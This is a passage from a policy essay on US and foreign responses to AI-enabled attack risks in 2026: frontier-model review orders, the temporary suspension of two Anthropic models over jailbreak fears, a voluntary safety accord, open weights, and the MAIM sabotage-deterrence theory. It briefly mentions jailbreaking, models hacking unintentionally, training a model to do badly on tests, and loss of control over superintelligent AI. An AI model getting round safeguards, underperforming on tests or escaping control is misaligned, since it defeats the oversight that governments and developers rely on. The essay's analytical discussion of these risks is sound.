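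The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), cut the period to 30 days. Government specialists are to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The NSA director then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and a developer can ask for that decision while still building the model.

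If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". These partners, which the government helps to choose, could include companies that run power or water systems. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a licence or permit for new models.

The purpose is to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally strong model. This is deterrence by denial, and it makes sense for software. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this approach to how governments treat lasers and sensors, which have both civilian and military uses. It also points out that a developer can decline to take part, that the threshold may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the danger. The order came with no new money, and the Treasury,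 which is to lead a new clearinghouse for software flaws, had not specifically asked Congress to fund one.

The order also moved responsibility towards the security agencies. The civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology, which usually handles AI standards, has only a consultative role, according to a law firm's analysis in the National Law Review (2026). Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff and to help companies protect their data centres. The United States was trying to acquire these capabilities while keeping them from others, as nuclear states have done.

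### Switching off a model

On 12 June, ten days after ruling out licences, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, while Mythos 5 was a version with fewer safeguards, available to selected users. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality. The order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

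Officials feared that attackers could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. According to the company, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but if its description is accurate, the ban kept very little from attackers.

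Anthropic also admitted that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. Demanding perfect safeguards would in effect ban the models, so a government that wants to allow them needs some way to decide how much risk is tolerable. This is difficult because there is no unit for measuring a partly effective safeguard, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium.

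The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on procedures for future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the right to reimpose the controls. The same day, John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Some European lawmakers concluded from the episode that Washington had a "kill switch" over technology their countries used.

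By the earlier test, which separates changes in words from changes in authority and action, the June directive was a bigger change than the June order. It deprived a company of its best product for nineteen days and put pressure on other AI companies. OpenAI soon limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said the process was not "quite" what the company thought optimal. A formally voluntary framework is much less voluntary when the official making the request can shut off the product. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system.

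The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it was still unpublished in mid-October. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review such models but objects that developers cannot tell in advance whether theirs will qualify. When the US government controlled the export of encryption, it kept its assessment methods secret but published the key lengths that triggered a review.

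The closest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. Computation is easy to measure beforehand, but a company can train a model just below the threshold and then improve it with little extra computation. As methods become more efficient, the same amount of computation also produces a more dangerous model. De Mooy would use a public threshold only to decide which models need a closer look, and would let a developer release its model if the government missed its deadline.

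Her proposal would do the government little harm. Keeping the hacking tests secret is useful, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. But attackers would probably gain little from knowing how many models the government had reviewed or how long the reviews took.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House and signed two documents on AI that sounded more important than they were. One ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official writing. The full text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not change the technology's legal definition and contains no safety rules.

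The other was an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Each company promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- controls to monitor models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as well as unintended hacking by the models themselves
- an internal team to check that those controls work
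- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest.

The outside audit is the most useful of these, because companies otherwise test their own products. But the accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, and no penalty for breaking a promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to police themselves", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

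Biden obtained voluntary promises from a similar group of companies in 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. The 2026 signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn their commitments into law "over time", and Congress is considering a bill with many of the same elements, the FRONTIER Act. On 4 October, Trump also set up a group of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

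The accord covers biology, which the June order does not.

| Measure | Hacking | Biology and chemistry | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Tests of frontier models | Tests of frontier models; screening of DNA orders | Recommendations |
| Presidential order, 2 June 2026 | Classified tests and early access | Not covered | Voluntary for developers |
| Export directive, 12 June 2026 | Reason for the ban | Not the stated concern | Compulsory, lifted after 18 days |
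| Accord, 29 September 2026 | Company controls and audits | Company controls and audits | Voluntary |

Washington has thus paid most attention to cyber attacks, which have killed almost nobody. It has practical reasons for this. Mythos Preview had demonstrated its hacking ability, and the NSA employs people who can judge it. A model can also attack a simulated network within days, while Active Site's laboratory trial took eight weeks, longer than the whole period of early access. Still, a pathogen could kill far more people than any known cyber attack, and for now the company that sells a model is the main judge of whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

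The Pentagon has a separate dispute with Anthropic over a company's power to restrict how the government uses its AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued after the Pentagon refused and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using its technology.

In August a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That ruling still stood in mid-November. The dispute has little to do with keeping AI from attackers, but it meant the government was punishing a company whose cooperation it needed to review frontier models. By July the two sides had reached an "uneasy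 truce", according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures works on a model once its developer has published the weights. Anyone can then run it on their own computers, where no company sees the questions, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The government could cut off access to Fable 5 because Anthropic ran it on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, a directive would have stopped new downloads from Anthropic's website, but every existing copy would have kept working. Chinese companies publish some of the best downloadable models, and the US government could not prevent their release even with a licensing law.

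Publishing weights has benefits. Outside researchers can examine a model for faults, small companies can build on it, and nobody can switch it off, which matters to Europeans after what happened in June. A developer can also make a model partly open by publishing the weights without the training data, or by letting approved researchers inspect the model without letting them copy it.

Control over closed models mainly delays attackers' access to the most dangerous abilities. If a downloadable model gains such an ability nine months after a closed model does, even perfect control of the closed model delays attackers by nine months at most.

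Nine months helps people who repair software a lot if they use it, and the June order's clearinghouse and early access for trusted partners are sensible ways to do so. It helps much less in biology, because vaccines and treatments take years to develop, and a downloadable model would arrive long before a defence against what it could help make. Controls on DNA orders and laboratory supplies are a better approach for biology, because an attacker needs DNA and supplies whichever model he uses. The United States has these priorities nearly backwards, since its most elaborate controls apply to models and it has made no comparable new effort to control materials.

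### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Controls on American companies do not restrain a rival government that is building its own models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes restraining other great powers by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Dan Hendrycks runs an AI safety organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. They also want non-proliferation, to keep terrorists from getting AI models that can hack or do the work of a virologist.

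Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the first state to build superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might be able to disarm its rivals or might lose control of the AI. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would rather wreck the project than wait. They could use anything from hidden tampering by hackers to missile strikes on data centres. If every state knows this, none can expect to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

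MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction is deterrence by punishment, because each side threatens to destroy the other's cities after an attack. MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because the threat is to make the project fail. That threat is more credible, because tampering with a computer would harm the saboteur far less than a nuclear war would. But a state that loses only a project can try again. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of surviving sabotage, the chance that at least one of five attempts survives is 67%.

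The Stuxnet cyberattack damaged Iran's centrifuges without starting a war, which supports the idea that states can safely sabotage a rival's AI project. But Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

A threat of sabotage also needs a red line that both sides recognise, and nobody knows exactly which AI project would make a country dominant. Hendrycks and colleagues single out the point at which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves, because progress might then be too fast for rivals to catch up. That threshold is clearer than "superintelligence", but companies hand over research to AI one task at a time, so there may be no particular day when human researchers stop being needed. Crossing it could therefore be harder to recognise than a missile launch, and a rival might mistake an ordinary advance for the decisive one or discover the decisive one too late.

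Progress is also hard to observe. Satellite images can show how many data centres a country has, but not whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a better model. Counting chips can mislead too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American observers with R1, a model that rivalled much more expensive ones. Supporters of MAIM can reply that governments spy on each other well and that AI companies, with thousands of employees, are easier to penetrate than a missile base. That is probably true of the companies today, though a state that feared sabotage would have reason to make them more secretive.

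Escalation is the most serious problem. Suppose a government gives a rival's project a 10% chance of achieving dominance, and thinks that sabotage would stop it but carry a 5% risk of war. Sabotage looks worthwhile if the government considers the rival's dominance more than half as bad as war. If the true chance of dominance is 1%, dominance would have to be more than five times as bad as war to justify sabotage. A frightened government could easily overestimate the chance of dominance, as the Bush administration overestimated the threat from Iraq.

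A state considering a strike on a rival's AI project would also be under pressure to act early, before the rival could spread its work over many sites or copy the finished weights. At that stage, its evidence would be weakest. Such a strike would have an identifiable target, but it would be preventive rather than preemptive, and would share most of the weaknesses of the 2002 US argument for striking first.

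To reduce the risk, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states explain in advance which steps they would take, beginning with the mildest, so that a rival would not mistake a cyber attack on a data centre for the start of a war. States could also build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and agree to inspections that would show whether anyone had exceeded a set limit.

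*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) develops the main reply to critics, which is that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent superiority. On this view, governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a theory of it, and agreed rules would make sabotage less dangerous.

States may be tempted to sabotage rival AI projects even without the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), but that does not mean threats of sabotage would deter anybody. American officials describe AI as a race for global dominance, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, repeated after the September meeting that "whoever wins AI wins". They may mean commercial leadership, but a Chinese planner who took the words literally would see the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent. If the threat of sabotage already restrained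 Washington, its officials would presumably talk about the race more carefully.

MAIM also conflicts with non-proliferation. To keep a dangerous model from thieves and terrorists, a government should guard the data centres, vet the staff and hide the work. Trump's June memorandum told officials to help companies guard their data centres. Each of these precautions also makes it harder for a rival to see what a project is doing and to sabotage it if necessary. Inspections could ease the conflict, but they would require the United States and China to let each other's experts near their most valuable secrets.

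## Whether the historical precedents carry over to AI

Governments have so far met the threat of AI-enabled attack mostly with policies they already had. The case for expecting them to go further is an argument from precedent:

1. In the past, governments that feared a new mass-casualty capability changed their doctrine.
2. AI is now producing a similar fear.
3. Governments will therefore change their doctrine again, in a similar way.

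### Fears that changed little

The usual precedents are a biased sample, because people remember the fears that changed doctrine and forget the others. Since 2001, for example, advisers to Congress have warned that a nuclear explosion high above the United States could disable the power grid with an electromagnetic pulse. In 2019, President Trump told agencies to prepare for such a pulse, but the warnings have not changed the country's stated policy on using force. The American armed forces neglected germ weapons for decades, and Clinton's directives of the 1990s described much of what Bush later feared but did not lead to a response comparable to Bush's.

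A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace is that if something has happened *s* times in *n* similar cases, the chance that it will happen next time is about (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If four out of four fears changed doctrine, the chance that the next one will is 5/6, or 83%. Adding four fears that did not change doctrine would lower the chance to 50%, and adding eight would lower it to 36%. Nobody has compiled a full list of such fears, and the cases may not be similar enough for the rule to apply.

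The fear of AI also differs from most of the earlier fears, which concerned a particular country, such as Germany in the 1930s. Part of the fear of AI concerns people nobody has identified. In a *Foreign Affairs* article published in Bulgarian by Dnes.bg as *Изкуственият интелект променя биологичните оръжия*, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall argues that this difference calls for a new doctrine. She thinks AI will let people outside secret state laboratories make deadly pathogens, so the American policy of ambiguous nuclear threats no longer suits its purpose, if it ever did. She may be right, but a government can keep a policy it knows is unsuitable because it has no better one.

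### Four precedents compared

| | What governments feared | What had been shown | What changed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers and gas | Hundreds of thousands of dead in British cities within weeks | Air raids on London in 1917–18; gas on battlefields | More bombers, then priority for fighters; gas masks for civilians | About 5 years to the first expansion, 20 to put fighters first |
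| Germ weapons | A cheap weapon that other countries might copy, with effects nobody could predict | 25 years of American development | The United States gave the weapons up; a treaty banned them | Months from review to decision, 6 years until the treaty was in force |
| Terrorism after 2001 | Terrorists with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Sarin in Tokyo; almost 3,000 deaths from hijacked aircraft; the anthrax letters | Preventive war; a large civilian biodefence programme | 1 year to the new strategy, 3 to quintuple biodefence spending |
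| Cyber attack | A crippled power grid and many deaths | Theft, leaks, wrecked centrifuges and a blackout of several hours | Constant operations in adversaries' networks | 6 years from Panetta's "cyber Pearl Harbor" speech, 34 from Reagan's directive |
| AI, so far | Small groups making pathogens or crippling infrastructure | Better attack plans on paper; automated hacking | Reviews of AI models; new biodefence documents | Under 4 years since the first uplift trials |

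The four changes in doctrine went in different directions. Britain built up its forces, Nixon gave up weapons, Bush went to war, and the cyber strategists of 2018 stopped relying on threats. These precedents therefore give very little support to the claim that fear of AI-enabled attacks will change doctrine "in a similar way".

The precedents are more informative about timing. The United States adopted a new doctrine about a year after the September 2001 attacks, but British ministers, without a comparable shock, took two decades to give priority to fighter aircraft. An AI-enabled attack that killed many people would probably bring a new doctrine quickly, and officials would probably build it from existing plans and aim it at an opponent they already suspected, as they did with Iraq. If no such attack happens, the lack of a new doctrine in 2026 is weak evidence that there will never be one.

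### The nuclear analogy

The atomic bomb is the precedent most often mentioned for AI, and it suggests a much larger change than any in the table. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who are affiliated with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that AI will require changes similar in scope to those the United States made after 1945. The country greatly expanded its spending on science, made deterrence the centre of its defence policy, cooperated with its main rival to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and built missile defences and bunkers.

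They also concede that AI does not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of a society. They are therefore asking for a response as large as the one to the bomb before anything comparable to Hiroshima has happened. Their recommendations include a bigger role for the national laboratories, so organisational interest may have influenced their judgement, as it probably influenced the Air Ministry's in the 1920s. But weapons scientists are well placed to notice when a technology is changing their field.

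*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, comes largely from private companies, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Specialists also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz replies that these differences can make the comparison useful, because it can show which policies are unlikely to work for AI.

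The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. In one of the works Hatz reviewed, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further. If this account is right, China is unlikely to accept controls on AI that would preserve an American lead. According to another work, Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, which suggests that even very strict secrecy would not keep rivals far behind.

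These warnings about which policies to choose are sensible, but they do not show that governments will choose any. People also draw opposite conclusions from the same history. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg, writing in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2026), use the record of arms control to argue that an arms control agreement on AI would be "a disastrous mistake".

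The most useful nuclear lesson for predicting doctrine may be how briefly governments were open to radical ideas. Hatz cites research by Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The Cold War then ended most of that discussion, so even a shock as great as Hiroshima gave reformers only a few years.

Nuclear deterrence may not transfer well either. The political scientist Yelena Biberman points out in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that there are two main types of nuclear weapon, while an engineered pathogen could take countless forms. She concludes that the use of such pathogens would be nearly impossible to deter and that diplomacy is the only solution. Her conclusion is nearly right for small groups but too strong for states, which still have a great deal to lose.

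### What is different about AI

The US government owned the atomic bomb, whereas companies own the leading AI models. Private ownership can speed up a change in doctrine, because the companies often discover a danger first and have reasons to publicise it. Trump signed his June 2026 order on frontier models within two months of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview. But private ownership also lets officials regulate the companies or accept their promises instead of changing military doctrine. Governments can leave such a problem unsolved for a long time, as they have with power grids and ports. According to the US Army War College's *Academic Year 2026–27 Annual Estimate of the Strategic Security Environment* (2026), the military does not directly control most of the domestic infrastructure it would need in a major war, and it is only beginning to assess how it would ask states and other agencies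 for help.

Some change in doctrine is almost certain, because armed forces will use AI for intelligence, targeting and drones whether or not anyone fears a pathogen. Generous and colleagues recommend studying how AI changes science as a whole, because a government that deals with threats one at a time may miss "a tsunami of change". But AI's many uses also make it hard to restrict. Nixon gave up weapons that few officers wanted, while nearly every part of the American government wants AI. A new doctrine for drones would also not support the argument from precedent, because fear of mass casualties would not have caused it.

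Software is easy to copy, which weakens both punishment and control. Nabi (2026) reports in *Biodefense Blind Spot* that the developers of Evo, the virus-designing model, left viruses that infect people out of its training data, but users added such data back within weeks of its release in 2024. Generous and colleagues think that preventing access to what AI can teach "seems impossible at the moment". If so, governments will have to depend more on defence, which is a good reason to expect new doctrine. However, Posen found that civilian leaders tend to force changes on their armed forces when a rival state becomes dangerous. Ministers may instead treat a few unknown people with a downloaded model as a problem for the police.

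AI can also repair some of the defences it breaks. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported using AI to produce 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, including ricin. DNA synthesis companies screen orders for such proteins, but several of their software tools did not reliably detect the redesigned versions, and could miss every redesign of some proteins. Updated tools caught 97%. Nabi describes the failures as proof that current defences are failing, but the update also shows that engineers can close much of a gap without any change in doctrine. The researchers warned that screening DNA sequences will not be enough, because future designs may not resemble anything in nature.

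A promising defence can also make a new doctrine possible, as radar did for British fighters. Nabi, like Mauroni, wants the United States to stop treating natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks as one problem. The government looks for new variants of known pathogens, and Nabi argues that this would miss a designed pathogen with no known relatives. He would rather monitor DNA orders and sales of laboratory equipment. That would be useful, but he underestimates ordinary disease surveillance, since doctors would still notice patients with an unexplained illness.

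The speed of AI progress may matter more than any other difference from the historical precedents. Generous and colleagues compare defence planning to keeping two clocks in sync, one for weapons programmes and one for science. Between 1994 and 2016, researchers improved the accuracy of their predictions for the most complex protein structures from about 14% to 32%. Google DeepMind's protein model, AlphaFold, reached an accuracy in 2020 that would have taken until the 2070s at that rate. The US Navy began building its first Columbia-class submarine the same year, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late this century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

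Generous and colleagues also predicted that AI would make long-shot research cheap. They estimated that half a dozen mathematicians might spend a year and about a million dollars on one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, the kind of discovery that can make an old policy untenable very quickly.

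But speed also discourages governments from writing doctrine, which may be out of date by the time they finish it. The Biden administration took a year and a half to publish its defence strategy. If AI's hacking abilities double every four months, as the British government estimated in 2026, they would grow about 23-fold in that time. The threat may grow more slowly, because scores on hacking tests don't measure danger. Governments have also been reluctant to pay in advance for protection against threats that may never appear. To address this, RAND recommends biodefence measures that should be useful however the technology develops.

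### What the American strategies leave out

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), published that December, contains almost nothing about AI-enabled attacks. If fear of such attacks were already reshaping American doctrine, it should be visible in the government's main strategies. The White House treats AI as a source of wealth and military advantage, and wants American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing to "drive the world forward". It promises infrastructure that can withstand foreign threats and better ways to detect and answer attacks on American networks, but does not discuss biological or chemical weapons, or attackers who use AI.

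The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, published its *2026 National Defense Strategy* in January 2026. The strategy mentions AI once, as a way to increase arms production, and "weapons of mass destruction" once, in connection with North Korea. It promises to strengthen cyber defences for the military and for "certain civilian targets", and to develop other ways to deter or weaken cyber threats. It explains deterrence by denial clearly, but applies it to China's armed forces in the Pacific.

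These omissions are weaker evidence than they seem. In its strategy, the White House criticises the custom of mentioning every issue so that no omission looks like a blind spot. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the public defence strategy is meant to summarise a longer classified document, although it is unclear whether the administration has written one. Recent summaries average 18 pages, compared with 86 for the reviews they replaced. The two strategies also came out before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though well after the company tightened its safeguards against biological misuse in 2025.

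Published strategies can also be a poor guide to what a government does. The US Army War College observes that both documents prioritized defending the homeland and the Western Hemisphere over fighting distant enemies, but that the 2026 war with Iran suggests this shift has not yet happened.

The first Trump administration paid more attention to terrorists with unconventional weapons and devoted a separate document to them, the *National Strategy for Countering WMD Terrorism* (2018). By then, Islamic State had used chemical weapons in the Middle East, and the administration assumed that the most fanatical groups would seek weapons of mass destruction.

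The White House returned to the threat of terrorists using weapons of mass destruction in its counterterrorism strategy of May 2026, a month after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The strategy calls keeping these weapons from terrorists a "no-fail mission", according to HSToday's *White House Releases 2026 Counterterrorism Strategy*. The Jerusalem Post reports that it ranks their use as the most dangerous terrorist threat to America and especially emphasizes nuclear and radiological devices. AI matters least for those devices, because the main obstacle is getting the material. In PBS's *New U.S. counterterror strategy focuses on drug cartels but omits right-wing extremism*, the terrorism analyst Colin Clarke complains that the strategy "barely engages" with new technologies, including AI.

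Staffing and budgets are better evidence than these documents, and they show little sign of a new doctrine. The administration's biodefence team has shrunk and its new safeguards are late, according to a Washington Post story summarised by Homeland Security News Wire. Nabi reports a proposed 35% budget cut for the federal centre that tests AI models for biological risks. The cut was proposed before the June 2026 order, which gave government testing of AI models a larger role but no new money.

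### Britain, NATO, China and Russia

In its 2021 review of security policy, the British government judged it likely that terrorists would carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as the use of AI for cyber attacks and for making chemical and biological weapons. The new focus improved the government's ability to judge the threat, but the institute tests models and has no role in decisions about using force. The reservation about emerging technologies in Britain's nuclear policy is closer to a change of doctrine, but it dates from 2021, before the current generation of AI models.

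NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept, the alliance's main statement of purpose, discusses unconventional weapons and new technologies separately. In 2024 NATO adopted a strategy on developing and using biotechnology for defence. Both texts leave each ally to decide how it would respond to an AI-enabled attack.

Chinese officials have described the danger much as American officials do. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published a revised AI safety framework warning that extremists and terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Chinese military writers also see an opportunity. Biberman quotes the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, which calls biotechnology "a brand-new territory for the expansion of national security". Since 1964 China has promised never to use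 nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, so its stated policy rules out a nuclear response to a biological attack. If its leaders came to fear such an attack as much as some Americans do, they would have to rely on defence and conventional force, or abandon that promise.

Russian leaders have talked about biological attacks mainly as something states do to each other. In 2012 Vladimir Putin predicted that new kinds of weapons, some based on genetics, would overtake nuclear arms as instruments of policy. Ten years later his government accused the United States of funding military laboratories in Ukraine and planning to spread pathogens with birds and bats. The State Department called the accusations "absurd". Biberman fears that repeated false alarms will make governments slower to respond to a real one. They also keep attention on rival states, and a government that expects a biological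 attack to come from a rival state has little reason to rewrite a doctrine designed for that threat.
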